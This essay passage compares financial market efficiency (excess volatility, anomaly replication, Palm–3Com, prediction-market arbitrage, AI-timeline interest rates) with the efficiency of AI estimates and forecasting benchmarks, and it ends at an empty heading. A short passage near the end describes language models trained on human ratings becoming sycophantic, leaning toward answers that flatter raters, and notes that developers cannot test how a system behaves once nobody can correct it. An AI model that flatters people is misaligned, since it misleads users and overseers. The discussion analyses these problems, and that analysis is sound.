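A good forecast varies less than the thing it forecasts. Shiller took American share prices since 1871 and calculated what each year's price would have been if investors had known the dividends that followed. This perfect-foresight price moved smoothly, while the actual price swung widely around it. Shiller estimated that prices were five to thirteen times too volatile for news about dividends to explain.

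His calculation used a constant discount rate, the yearly return that investors require. Suppose a share's dividend grows by 2 percent a year forever. If investors require 7 percent, the share is worth 20 times its next dividend, and if they require 8 percent, it is worth 16.7 times. The price can therefore fall by a sixth without any news about the company. The slides for Fama's Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (Fama 2018), put the word "bubbles" in quotation marks and include a regression that predicts returns from the ratio of dividends to prices, under the heading of expected returns that change over time. On this view, prices are low in a slump because frightened investors require higher returns, and later returns are high for the same reason.

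Both sides accept that when prices are high compared with dividends, returns over the following years tend to be lower. One side attributes this to changing risk premiums and the other to investors' changing moods. Fama and Shiller shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Lars Peter Hansen, and Campbell (2014) argues that their work forms a coherent whole despite the disagreements.

Shiller's test would be much less open to dispute if researchers applied it to an AI's estimates, since those estimates contain no discount rate. In the earlier bell-curve example, X has variance 1, and an AI that reports half of its one signal produces estimates with variance 0.5. An AI that reported the signal itself would produce estimates with variance 2, more than the variance of X, so the test would detect the error.

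### How many of the patterns are real

Researchers have reported hundreds of anomalies, and some of them must be due to chance. Jegadeesh and Titman describe an early example from 1967, when Robert Levy announced a profitable rule for buying shares that stood well above their recent average price. He had examined 68 rules before choosing it. When Michael Jensen and George Bennington tested the rule, mostly on data from other years, it did no better than buying and holding shares.

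Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu (2016) counted 316 factors that published papers had offered as explanations of returns. The usual standard is a t-statistic of about 2, meaning the average return is twice its standard error. Some worthless factors pass this test by luck, and nobody knows how many factors researchers tested without publishing. Harvey and colleagues concluded that most claimed findings in the field were probably false and suggested requiring a t-statistic above 3. Jegadeesh and Titman's main strategy narrowly meets that standard, with a t-statistic of 3.07.

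In *Replicating Anomalies* (2020), Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang rebuilt 452 anomalies while limiting the influence of the smallest companies, which make up about 60 percent of listed shares but only 3 percent of the market's value. About 65 percent of the anomalies failed the usual test of statistical significance, and 82 percent failed a stricter one. By contrast, in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023), Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen studied 153 factors in 93 countries and judged that about 82 percent held up.

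The results differ partly because the teams counted different things. Jensen and colleagues left out factors that the original papers had never found significant, and they measured returns beyond those that beta explains. They also used a statistical model in which evidence for one factor supports similar ones, which makes sense if dozens of factors are versions of a few underlying patterns. Both results can be right if there are a modest number of real patterns and researchers have reported many of them several times. Neither result changes the fact that the effects are largest in small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade.

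Whether an investor can profit from an anomaly depends on trading costs as well as on the statistical evidence for it. Andrew Chen and Mihail Velikov estimated in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies* (2023) that an investor could expect an average of 0.04 percent a month from about 200 anomalies after trading costs, based on returns since the anomalies were published and trading became electronic.

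### Patterns that machines find

Computers have made it very easy to search for patterns in share returns. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Andrew Chen, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Tom Zimmermann sorted shares by 29,000 accounting ratios and kept the ratios that had predicted returns. About half of the predictability remained in later years, roughly the same as for patterns that academics had published with a theory. So the theories added little, but the half that remained suggests that many patterns in past returns are not accidents.

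*AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2025), by Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov, describes a program that searched more than 30,000 signals that might predict share returns and kept the 96 that passed a strict set of tests. Language models then wrote three complete papers about each signal, with a different explanation in each paper. A persuasive explanation of a pattern is therefore weak evidence that the pattern will continue.

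Machine learning also combines many weak signals into one forecast. Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu (2020), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, trained neural networks on 94 characteristics of nearly 30,000 American shares. The best network explained about 0.4 percent of the variation in monthly returns in years outside its training data. Investing on its forecasts earned more than twice as much return for a given amount of risk as a leading older method. Doron Avramov, Si Cheng and Lior Metzker (2023) found that much of the profit from such forecasts came from shares that are hard to trade or sell short.

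*The Impressive Markets Hypothesis*, an April 2026 paper by William Ezratty and three colleagues at the asset manager BlackRock, finds that share prices are as informative as ever, according to a summary by Interactive Brokers. It disputes the popular view that social media and meme stocks have made markets less rational, arguing that prices still forecast companies' later performance well. Prices could do this and still be slightly wrong in ways that a neural network can detect.

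### Does a pattern disappear once people notice it?

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Markets are Anti-Inductive*, argues that induction, or expecting a pattern to continue because it has held so far, is a bad habit in finance. His example is a coin of unknown bias that has landed heads nine times out of nine. A standard rule of probability adds one to the number of heads and two to the number of flips, giving a 10/11 chance of another head. If coins behaved like prices, he jokes, the odds would return to fifty-fifty because everyone had seen the heads.

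A commenter under the post objected that beliefs can't change a coin. What they change is the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the next flip is heads. That price should be 10/11, or about 91 cents. After another head the price of a ticket on the following flip would be 11/12, and after a tail it would be 10/12. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

10/11 × 11/12 + 1/11 × 10/12 = 10/11.

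So buyers can expect heads and still expect no profit. The commenter said that events can be predictable even when prices are not. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the example as a humorous exaggeration.

Another commenter asked why momentum wouldn't make markets inductive, since traders who take a rising price as a sign of further rises will buy and push it up. Someone replied that the rise stops once all such traders have bought. Jegadeesh and Titman found gains over a year and losses over the next two, which fits both comments.

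In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff followed 97 published patterns in share returns past the years that the original researchers had studied. Between the end of the original data and publication, when few investors could have read the research, returns were 26 percent lower than in the original data, probably because the original results were partly luck. After publication, returns were 58 percent lower than in the original data. McLean and Pontiff estimate that investors who read the research and traded on it caused the further drop of 32 percentage points. The patterns faded least among shares that are costly to trade.

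Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller (2020) tested 241 anomalies in 39 countries and found that returns fell reliably after publication only in the United States. "Anti-inductive" therefore describes a tendency, which depends on how much money traders can make from a pattern and how easily they can act on it. Even in the United States, over 40 percent of the average return remained after publication. A risk premium may not fade at all, since it is the reward investors demand for bearing risk. For example, shares still tend to earn more than savings accounts, although this has been widely known for a century.

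Unlike a market, an AI model with fixed weights doesn't correct an error when people profit from it. The weights are numbers inside the model that are set by training, and developers usually stop changing them before release. If a user notices that the model's estimates of building costs run 10 percent low, they will probably run 10 percent low next month too, however many people know about it. Past errors are therefore a good guide to future ones, and an observer who keeps records, like the rival forecaster in Foster and Hart's proof, can use them to predict better than the model for as long as it stays the same. The developer can correct the fault in the next version, or the model may read about it if it can search the web. A superintelligence that kept learning would presumably notice the fault by itself. But its efficiency relative to people would then depend on continued correction,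 as a market's does, and it could lose that efficiency if it stopped learning.

### The record of professional investors

If patterns in share returns were easy to exploit, professional investors should be using them to beat the market. Indexology Blog's *Measuring the Managers* (2026) reports that most funds that pick large American shares beat the S&P 500 index in only three of the 25 years on record. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) found that 67 percent trailed it in the first half of 2026, compared with 79 percent in 2025. Swedroe's *Active Management's Persistent Failure* reports that 95 percent of American share funds, including those that closed along the way, fell short of a broad market index over the twenty years to 2025. Ganti and colleagues work for S&P, which earns fees from funds that copy its indices. Morningstar's *Active fund manager success rates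 ticked up* (2026), which covers over 9,000 funds, also found that most active managers lag comparable index funds.

These figures are weaker evidence for efficiency than they appear. In 1991 William Sharpe pointed out that all investors together own the whole market, so the average actively managed dollar must earn the market's return before costs and less after them. This would be true even if prices were badly wrong. Professionals could still gain at the expense of amateurs, but the funds' returns don't show such gains. Fees don't fully explain the funds' underperformance, either. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* reports that 67 percent of large-company accounts run for institutions trailed the S&P 500 in 2025 before fees.

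A half-year's results can also reflect what a fund happens to own. Only 35 percent of American funds that buy small foreign companies trailed their index in the first half of 2026. Ganti and colleagues point out that this index rose by 6 percent, while larger foreign companies did better. Managers who held some of those larger companies beat the index without necessarily judging any company better than the market did.

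Whether funds keep performing well is a better test of skill, because luck doesn't last. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* shows that, of the funds for large American shares that ranked in the top half in the first year, 4.5 percent stayed there for the next four. If the rankings were random, one in 16, or 6.25 percent, would have done so.

In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2010), Fama and French simulated 10,000 histories of American share funds from 1984 to 2006 in which no manager had any skill, and compared the best and worst simulated records with the real ones. After costs, few real funds did better than luck could explain. With costs added back, the best funds did better and the worst funds did worse than luck alone could explain. Fama and French estimated that true skill varied between funds with a standard deviation of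 about 1.25 percent a year.

Poor returns to a fund's investors don't show that its manager lacks skill, as Jonathan Berk and Richard Green argued in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004). Suppose a manager has only a few good ideas, so a fund of S billion dollars beats the market by 4 − S percent before a fee of 1 percent. Investors earn an excess return of 3 − S percent, and they add money as long as this is above zero. The fund stops growing at $3 billion, when its investors do no better than the market. The manager then collects $30 million a year in fees, which is the fund's entire gain over the market, so her skill doesn't show up in the investors' returns.

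### Medallion and Buffett

The Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, has the best investment record ever documented. In *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* (2020), Bradford Cornell calculates that it returned 63.3 percent a year from 1988 to 2018 before fees, and that $100 would have grown to $398.7 million. It had no losing year. Its beta was negative, meaning that it tended to do better when the market fell, so a risk premium can't explain its returns, and defenders of strict efficiency can't use the joint hypothesis problem to dismiss them.

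Medallion does not seem to have foreseen large moves in individual prices. Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), quotes one of its leaders, Robert Mercer, as saying that it was right about 50.75 percent of the time. If each trade wins or loses $1, the average gain at those odds is 1.5 cents. After 10,000 independent trades, the expected profit is $150 with a standard deviation of about $100, so the chance of a loss is about 7 percent. After a million trades, the expected profit is $15,000 with a standard deviation of about $1,000, and a loss is practically impossible.

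Renaissance also kept its methods secret, limited the fund's size and eventually closed it to nearly everyone except its staff. It avoided both the decline in returns that follows publication of a strategy and the growth that absorbs profits in Berk and Green's model, so its small advantage lasted for thirty years.

Warren Buffett's $12 billion gain from Bank of America, which If Anyone Builds It offers as an exception to efficiency, is less clearly a case of predicting better than the market. In August 2011 his company, Berkshire Hathaway, paid $5 billion for preferred shares with a 6 percent dividend, plus the right to buy 700 million ordinary shares at about $7.14 each at any time in the next ten years. By 2017 the ordinary shares were worth about $24 each, and the right alone was worth nearly $12 billion. Ordinary investors could not get these terms on the stock exchange. The bank offered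 them because it was in trouble and Buffett's support reassured others. He correctly judged that the bank would recover, but part of the profit was payment for his money and reputation.

Buffett's longer record is a stronger exception, though it also raises the joint hypothesis problem. In *Buffett's Alpha* (2018), Andrea Frazzini, David Kabiller and Lasse Pedersen found that most of it matches the returns from buying safe, profitable companies with borrowed money. Whether those returns were a reward for risk or came from exploiting pricing errors depends on the model of normal returns.

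### Does the 10 percent example survive?

On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives the example that nobody can reliably predict 10 percent changes in the share prices of S&P 500 companies over a month. Gu and colleagues' network shows how far the best published forecasts fall short of that. If a forecast explains 0.4 percent of the variation in returns, its correlation with them is √0.004, or about 0.063. Suppose a large company's monthly return has a standard deviation of 9 percent. The network's forecasts typically differ from the average by about 0.57 percentage points. If returns follow a bell curve, a typical favorable forecast raises the chance of a gain above 10 percent from about 13 percent to about 15 percent.

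No plausible theory of risk could explain the premium of 10 percent a month that Yudkowsky rules out, which would compound to more than 200 percent a year. His example therefore avoids the joint hypothesis problem, unlike a claim about 1 percent a month, the size of the momentum effect.

The example needs some limits. People can foresee that a 10 percent move in one direction or the other is likely, for instance just before an earnings report or during a panic. A few people may also see a particular event coming, as the friends of Yudkowsky and Soares did with the COVID lockdowns. The example is only about predictions that are reliable and repeatable. A forum post called *The EMH is False* claims much more, that trades with very little risk were returning at least 5 percent a month. At that rate $10,000 would become $1 million in under eight years. Professional traders would have every reason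 to invest large sums at that return if they could, so such trades can exist only for small amounts or for short periods.

The word "efficient" also becomes less accurate as the horizon lengthens, because the predictable part of a return grows in proportion to time and the random part only with its square root. Take a premium of 5 percent a year and a standard deviation of 16 percent for the market as a whole, and ignore compounding:

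| Period | Average premium | Standard deviation | Chance that shares beat a safe asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.02% | 1.0% | 51% |
| One month | 0.4% | 4.6% | 54% |
| One year | 5% | 16% | 62% |
| Twenty-five years | 125% | 80% | 94% |

A forecast that the market will be at today's level in 25 years would be wrong in a way anyone could foresee, so Yudkowsky limits the comparison to short-term prices.

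Pooling shares has an effect similar to waiting. An observer with a list of last year's winners can predict almost nothing about next month's price of any one of them, but she can expect a few hundred of them together to do slightly better than average. The market is therefore not efficient relative to her by the strict definition, since she can foresee the direction of an error, but it is efficient in the looser sense that the error is too small to matter for any single share and probably too small to cover the cost of trading.

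If an AI's estimates were about as good as large companies' share prices, people could find small biases in whole classes of estimates by studying thousands of past ones. But when disputing a single estimate, they would have no good reason to expect a large error in either direction.

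## Prices that were plainly wrong

People can always dispute an anomaly in share returns by proposing a risk that explains it. It is much harder to dispute a mispricing when the two prices are related by arithmetic. If one asset is a bundle that contains another, the bundle can't be worth less than its contents, whatever theory of risk investors hold.

### 3Com and Palm

3Com, an American maker of computer networking equipment, owned Palm, which made handheld computers. On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold about 5 percent of Palm to the public. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders before the end of the year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. 3Com also had a profitable business and more than $10 a share in cash and securities.

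Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, take the closing prices from the first day of trading, $95.06 for Palm and $81.81 for 3Com. The Palm shares attached to one 3Com share were worth

1.525 × $95.06 = $144.97,

so the rest of 3Com was apparently worth

$81.81 − $144.97 = −$63.16 a share,

or about −$22 billion in all. A company's shares can't be worth less than nothing, because shareholders don't have to pay its debts. Newspapers pointed out the absurdity the next day, but the figure stayed below zero until early May.

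In principle, a trader could have bought 100 shares of 3Com, sold 152.5 borrowed Palm shares, kept the $6,316 difference, and repaid the loan with the Palm shares she later received from 3Com. But few Palm shares were available to borrow. 3Com couldn't lend its 95 percent because it had not registered those shares for public trading. The brokers and institutions that controlled much of the rest had generally agreed not to lend them at first, and small investors' shares rarely reached the lending market. Short sales amounted to 19 percent of the publicly traded Palm shares at the first monthly count, 45 percent at the second, and 148 percent in July. The figure can exceed 100 percent because someone who buys a borrowed share can lend it again. The price gap shrank as more shares became available to short.

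Palm's options show how costly the shortage was. A trader could bet against Palm without borrowing shares by buying the right to sell a Palm share and selling someone else the right to buy one. On 17 March, when Palm traded at $55.25, this was equivalent to selling it short at $39.12 until November. Using options with about six months to run, Lamont and Thaler calculate that the rest of 3Com was worth $1.56 a share, which is low but no longer impossible. Lamont made money on the few occasions when traders could profit even by using options.

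The error therefore required buyers who would overpay and a barrier that stopped other people from selling to them. Lamont and Thaler separate two claims that people often merge in the EMH, that excess returns are hard to earn and that prices are correct. Palm's price was consistent with the first claim but not the second. Between the first day's close and the distribution of the shares in July, Palm fell by 61 percent and 3Com by 17 percent. Simple multiplication had been enough to foresee which share was too expensive relative to the other. Lamont and Thaler found five similar cases among 18 such sales between 1996 and 2000.

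Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024) argue in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles* that the prices were rational. Owners of the traded Palm shares could lend them for fees of up to 60 percent a year, but 3Com could not lend the Palm shares it held, so the two kinds of share had different values. 3Com could also have canceled the distribution. This explains well how the gap survived, but not why anyone held Palm shares without lending them. At any moment somebody must own each share without having lent it, and that owner collects no fee.

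Cherkes and colleagues accept that this puzzle remains and suggest that such owners doubted the distribution would happen. That explains why they didn't buy 3Com instead, but not why they ignored the options, which by mid-March offered the same exposure to Palm for 23 percent less, whether or not 3Com went ahead with the distribution. Some buyers seem to have simply paid too much for Palm.

### Royal Dutch and Shell

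Until 2005 the oil group Royal Dutch Shell had two parent companies, Royal Dutch in the Netherlands and Shell in Britain, which split its profits 60 to 40. Royal Dutch should therefore have been worth 1.5 times as much as Shell. Kenneth Froot and Emil Dabora (1999) found that between 1980 and 1995 the actual ratio ranged from roughly 35 percent below that level to 15 percent above it.

Both companies' shares were easy to trade and to short, so the explanation for Palm doesn't apply. Here, no date was set on which the two prices had to meet, so a trader who bet on the gap closing could see it widen first and run out of money. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management made this bet in 1997, when Royal Dutch was 8 to 10 percent too expensive. Losses elsewhere forced it to give up the position in 1998, when the gap was about 22 percent.

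### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

In the terms of Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria*, Palm's price was inefficient but nearly inexploitable, like house prices in Boomville. The same is often true of startup prices. When the photo-sharing company Color Labs raised $41 million, many users of a technology forum predicted that it would fail. The company later sold itself for $7 million, but nobody could have shorted it.

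Fees and trading limits can keep a price wrong just as effectively. During the 2016 election, prices implied that Hillary Clinton had a 60 percent chance of winning on the American prediction market PredictIt and an 80 percent chance on the international betting exchange Betfair. A share on these markets pays $1 if the event happens. Buying Clinton at 60 cents on PredictIt and Donald Trump at 20 cents on Betfair would cost 80 cents and return $1 if either won, a 25 percent gain.

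Yudkowsky looked into buying Clinton shares on PredictIt. The site took 10 percent of profits and 5 percent of withdrawals, and it allowed no more than $850 on each contract. After taxes, he would have expected to make little more than $30. He points out that without these rules other traders would already have corrected the price, so it makes no sense to complain that the rules kept him from free money. In 2024, according to Paul Kedrosky's *Kamala Harris, Prediction Markets, and the Limits to Arbitrage*, PredictIt and a newer market, Polymarket, still differed by nine points on Kamala Harris.

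Yudkowsky calls part of a society *adequate* at something if it leaves no obvious, cheap opportunity of that kind unused. He imagines a field in which researchers want citations and funders want prestige. A project that would save many lives for very little money can go undone there for years, although everyone can see it, because it offers neither reward. Traders correct prices because they make money by doing so, but in this field only someone who cares about the lives has a reason to do the neglected project.

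### Measuring arbitrage on prediction markets

Arbitrage means buying and selling equivalent assets at different prices for a near-certain profit. Prediction markets are a good place to measure it because their shares have fixed payoffs and many of their trades are public. Suppose three candidates are running and shares in their victories cost 45, 30 and 20 cents. Buying all three costs 95 cents and pays $1 whoever wins, a return of about 5 percent. That is excellent if the election is next week. If it is a year away, a savings account might pay nearly as much, so the error can last.

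Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimated that traders made about $40 million in arbitrage profits on Polymarket in the year to April 2025. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, found $291,424 for the same period. Saguillo and colleagues counted one account's purchases over about half an hour as a single arbitrage, even if the account skipped unlikely outcomes. Gebele and colleagues counted only trades that visibly locked in a payoff, and left out mismatches between the "yes" and "no" shares of a single question because Polymarket fills both from the same list of orders. The larger figure probably includes many ordinary bets, and the smaller one must miss arbitrage that took longer to complete.

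Gebele and colleagues' most useful result comes from a quirk in Polymarket's design. A "no" share pays $1 if its candidate loses. In a race among A, B and C, a "no" on A plus a "no" on B therefore pays $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins, the same as a dollar plus a "yes" on C. Polymarket lets traders immediately swap the two "no" shares for the dollar and the "yes", but not the reverse. In sampled hours from April and May 2026, they found 36 episodes in which prices were inconsistent in the direction the swap can fix, and 2,098 in the direction it can't. An older version of Polymarket had no swap, and there the two kinds of error were about equally common. The periods differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that errors become rare when traders can correct them without tying up their money.

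The remaining errors varied widely in how long they lasted. Of 624 episodes that Gebele and colleagues timed, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes, while the shorter ones in the direction without a swap had a median of 16 seconds. Competition has also reduced the median gain from a swap, from about a dollar in mid-2024 to about 8 cents in early 2026. Simpler markets have few errors left to exploit. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) identifies only seven exploitable episodes within single markets, out of 3,042 markets on basketball games.

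Prices on different platforms agree less well. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets*, matched equivalent questions across ten platforms and found average price differences of 2 to 4 percent after allowing for trading costs. A trader can't cancel a position on one platform against its opposite on another, so she must hold both until the event. She must also check that the questions are the same. Polymarket's question about New York's highest temperature uses readings from LaGuardia Airport, while Kalshi's uses readings from Central Park.

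Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, studied more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 American presidential campaign and found that arbitrage opportunities peaked in the final two weeks, when the wait for the result was short. This suggests that waiting doesn't fully explain the gaps, because they should then have narrowed as the election approached. New bettors may have been arriving faster than arbitrageurs could move money between platforms, though the timing alone isn't enough to establish this.

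### Shares before the COVID-19 crash

These errors were small or hard to exploit. A larger error in an easily traded price would do more damage to Yudkowsky's comparison, and the usual candidate is the American stock market in early 2020. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency a week later. The S&P 500 still reached a record on 19 February, then fell 34 percent by 23 March.

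Skeptics with a suitable brokerage account could bet against the index cheaply. But investors had already reacted to the virus. Stefano Ramelli and Alexander Wagner (2020) found in *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19* that companies exposed to trade with China did worse than others from early on. Investors apparently saw the outbreak as a Chinese problem.

It is hard to say how much further prices should have fallen. If investors saw a 5 percent chance of a pandemic that would cut share prices by 34 percent, the fair reduction was 1.7 percent, which is easy to miss among ordinary daily changes. If they saw a 50 percent chance, the fair reduction was 17 percent. We can't tell from the crash which probability was reasonable in February. Earlier alarms, such as SARS in 2003 and Ebola in 2014, had not led to worldwide crashes, and anyone who sold shares at each of them would have ended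 up with less money. The S&P 500 also passed its February record in August 2020, so February's prices may have been better estimates of long-run value than March's.

People who announced the danger in January and bet on it deserve credit for acting before the outcome was known, and some of them probably did know better than the market that month. But to show that they could do so reliably, they would need a record of forecasts about other alarms, including the ones that came to nothing. In Palm's case, arithmetic alone was enough to show that the price was wrong.

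### What interest rates imply about AI

The other disputed case is AI itself. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that bond prices implied that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, was probably decades away. The real interest rate is the rate after inflation. In standard economic models it is roughly

r = ρ + σg,

where g is the expected growth rate, σ measures how strongly people want to spread their spending evenly over time, and ρ measures how much they prefer having money now, including because they might die before spending it later.

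People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them very rich, and even less if they expect it to kill them. Either way, savings become scarce and real interest rates rise. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1 percent, growth of 2 percent a year gives a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. Uncertainty weakens the effect, because money matters less in the futures where everyone is rich, but it doesn't remove it. By the same formula, a one in ten chance of 30 percent growth over the next year, with 2 percent growth otherwise, would raise the one-year rate from about 3.0 to 5.3 percent.

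The real rate on 30-year American government bonds was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or the bond market was badly wrong. They estimated that if the market was wrong, people who knew better could make $1 trillion from American government bonds alone. A later academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), draws the same link between AI and interest rates.

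The best reply is that a bet on transformative AI would pay out too late to be worth making. Imagine a machine that will pay $100 the day after transformative AI arrives, when its owner will be either dead or too rich to care. Even someone certain that day was close wouldn't pay much for it now. An investor who expects such a future can save less and spend more today, but tens of millions of people would have to do the same to move world interest rates. On this view, interest rates reflect what ordinary savers expect more than what the best-informed investors know.

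A comment published with *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the 2023 post, argues that funds pay analysts to find out which of two companies is worth more, but no client pays to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1 percent or 10 percent. If those were yearly chances, the formula would give real interest rates about nine percentage points apart.

This reply is strongest for extinction. People who expect powerful AI but think that money will still matter can bet on it, and many did so by buying shares in AI companies. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects to the formula because economic growth "is not really one thing." Workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI also have a reason to save more, which would lower rates.

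Since then both prices have moved in the direction that AI arriving sooner would imply, but by very different amounts. The 30-year real rate was about 2.5 percent in 2025, roughly a point higher than at the end of 2022, and government borrowing and central banks' policies could explain a rise of that size. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, was worth under $400 billion at the end of 2022 and passed $5 trillion in October 2025. Chow and colleagues had warned against reading share prices as forecasts of AI, partly because they can't reflect the risk of extinction. Nvidia's rise also doesn't prove that its shares were too cheap in 2022. A share with a one in ten chance of rising tenfold and a nine in ten chance of becoming worthless is fairly priced, but if it rises, it looks afterwards as if it had been an obvious bargain.

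Yudkowsky tells amateurs that they can't outguess the price of a large company's shares, yet he believes that AI may well kill everyone, which hardly any price reflects. These views are compatible because his claim about markets covers short-term prices that a trader can profit from correcting, and a bet on extinction never pays. This explanation doesn't cover people who say they foresaw the boom in AI shares, because traders could easily buy those shares. They are claiming an exception to efficiency, like the people who sold shares in February 2020. Such a claim is more convincing when someone names in advance what stops traders from correcting the price than when they make it whenever they disagree with the price.

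### Errors that training leaves alone

In all the clearer cases, people could see the error but either could not correct it or gained too little by doing so. A trained system can correct its own estimates without borrowing shares, so the obstacles that matter for it are those that keep it from noticing an error.

A superintelligence could also be plainly wrong, most simply on a question where it never receives feedback. Suppose developers train a model to estimate construction costs using the final bills of completed buildings. Builders abandon some projects because costs have run out of control, and those projects never produce a final bill. The model will therefore tend to guess too low for new projects. Any experienced builder could point this out, and more data of the same kind won't fix it. Other answers arrive too late for training, just as a bet on extinction would pay out too late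 for anyone to collect. One example is how an AI system would behave once nobody could correct it. Developers can score the system's answers about smaller, safer situations, but they have to hope that what it learns there carries over.

Feedback can also correct errors in only one direction, like the buyers in Boomville, who bought underpriced houses but could do nothing about overpriced ones. Human raters often give this kind of feedback. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. Training on such ratings removes mistakes the raters dislike but can strengthen mistakes that flatter them. Anyone who knows what the raters like to hear can then predict which way the model's answers will lean.

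Even when questions have no known answer, developers can check whether a model's estimates are consistent with each other, as Polymarket's swap does for prices. A model that answers each question separately may give the three candidates in an election chances that add up to 95 percent, and training can penalize this before anyone votes. But this check misses errors that are consistent with each other. If 3Com's shares had been as overpriced as Palm's in March 2000, the two prices would have implied a sensible positive value for the rest of 3Com, and nobody could have proved from them that either was wrong.

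## Forecasting tests of AI systems against people and markets

Questions about elections, interest rates or company results can be settled within weeks or months, so forecasts on them can expose errors that a consistency check would miss. Researchers compare the accuracy of AI systems, skilled people and prediction markets on the same questions. Until 2025 the best human forecasters usually beat the AI systems. By the autumn of 2026 the two were roughly level on short-term questions, and heavily traded markets remained hard for either to beat.

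### A test that needs two forecasts

Most reports of these contests give only the scores, but the forecaster with the better score can still make errors that the other could foresee. One way to check is to combine the two forecasts and see whether the combination beats the better one alone.

Suppose an AI gives an event the probability m, a person gives it the probability h, and X is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The observer gives the person's forecast a weight w:

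mix = m + w × (h − m).

Write D for the average squared gap between the two forecasts, and C for the average of (X − m) × (h − m), which is positive if the truth tends to lie on the person's side of the AI's forecast. The Brier score of the mix is then

B(mix) = B(m) − 2wC + w²D.

At w = 1 the mix is just the person's forecast, so B(h) = B(m) − 2C + D. Solving this for C gives the best weight, C / D, as

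w = 1/2 − (B(h) − B(m)) / 2D,

and the mix then scores B(m) − w²D.

If the AI knew everything the person knew and reported the conditional mean, its errors would be unrelated to anything he could say, so C and w would be zero. If w is 0.3, then when the person's forecast is higher than the AI's, the AI's is too low on average by about 0.3 times the gap. A worse forecaster can therefore improve a better one's forecasts, and does so whenever D is larger than the difference between their Brier scores.

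When two forecasters have equal scores, the best mix of their forecasts gives each a weight of one half, and it scores better than either if they ever disagree. So an AI system that only matches the best people is not efficient relative to an observer who also has their forecasts, unless its forecasts are the same as theirs. In practice the weight has to be estimated from earlier questions, and with only a few dozen questions, luck can make the estimate misleading.

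### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments. Half of the 500 questions in each round concern published data, such as share prices and interest rates. The other half come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The paper *ForecastBench* (2024) tested 17 language models, and 39 superforecasters answered the July 2024 round.

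The best AI entry on that round scored 0.133, well behind the superforecasters' median forecast, which scored 0.111. *AIA Forecaster*, a 2025 paper by Alur, Stadie and colleagues at a laboratory of the hedge fund Bridgewater, describes a system that closed the gap. Ten copies of a language model independently search the news and estimate a probability. Another copy identifies where the ten disagree and searches for facts to resolve the disagreements. The last step moves the resulting probability further from 50 percent.

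The table applies the formula for w to their scores on 498 questions. The last column shows how far apart two forecasts must typically be (the square root of D) for the weaker one to improve the AIA Forecaster's score of 0.1076.

| Other forecast | Brier score | Typical gap above which it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.1110 | 6 percentage points |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 0.1221 | 12 percentage points |
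| General public (median) | 0.1451 | 19 percentage points |

Alur and colleagues don't report the gaps, but forecasters who worked separately would very probably differ by more than 6 points. The superforecasters' median would therefore have improved the AI's forecasts, but the public's median may well not have.

Language models tend to produce forecasts that are too close to 50 percent, such as 60 percent when 85 would be right. Alur and colleagues corrected for this in a final step by multiplying the log-odds of each forecast by √3, which turns 70 percent into 81, and their system's score improved from 0.1140 to 0.1076. They took the √3 from earlier research instead of fitting it to their own questions, so anyone who knew that research could have foreseen the error in the uncorrected forecasts.

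### Leaked answers

The events in this test had already happened, so Alur and colleagues had to stop their system from finding the answers. A model predicting whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December 2024 may run an ordinary search for "Google stock price analysis" and find an article that reports the outcome. Search engines often misjudge when someone wrote or updated a page, so a date limit doesn't reliably keep such articles out.

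Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65 percent of search results leaked information. Removing every response their detector flagged changed the score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. However, they ran this check on ForecastBench questions. Because one forecast draws on many searches, leaks may also affect a larger share of questions than of search results. *AI forecasting in 2026* treats claims of parity based on past events as inconclusive because of such leaks. Alur and colleagues also ran a small live test on 64 open markets. The system scored 0.100 and the market price 0.111, but the sample is too small to establish a difference.

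### The claim of parity

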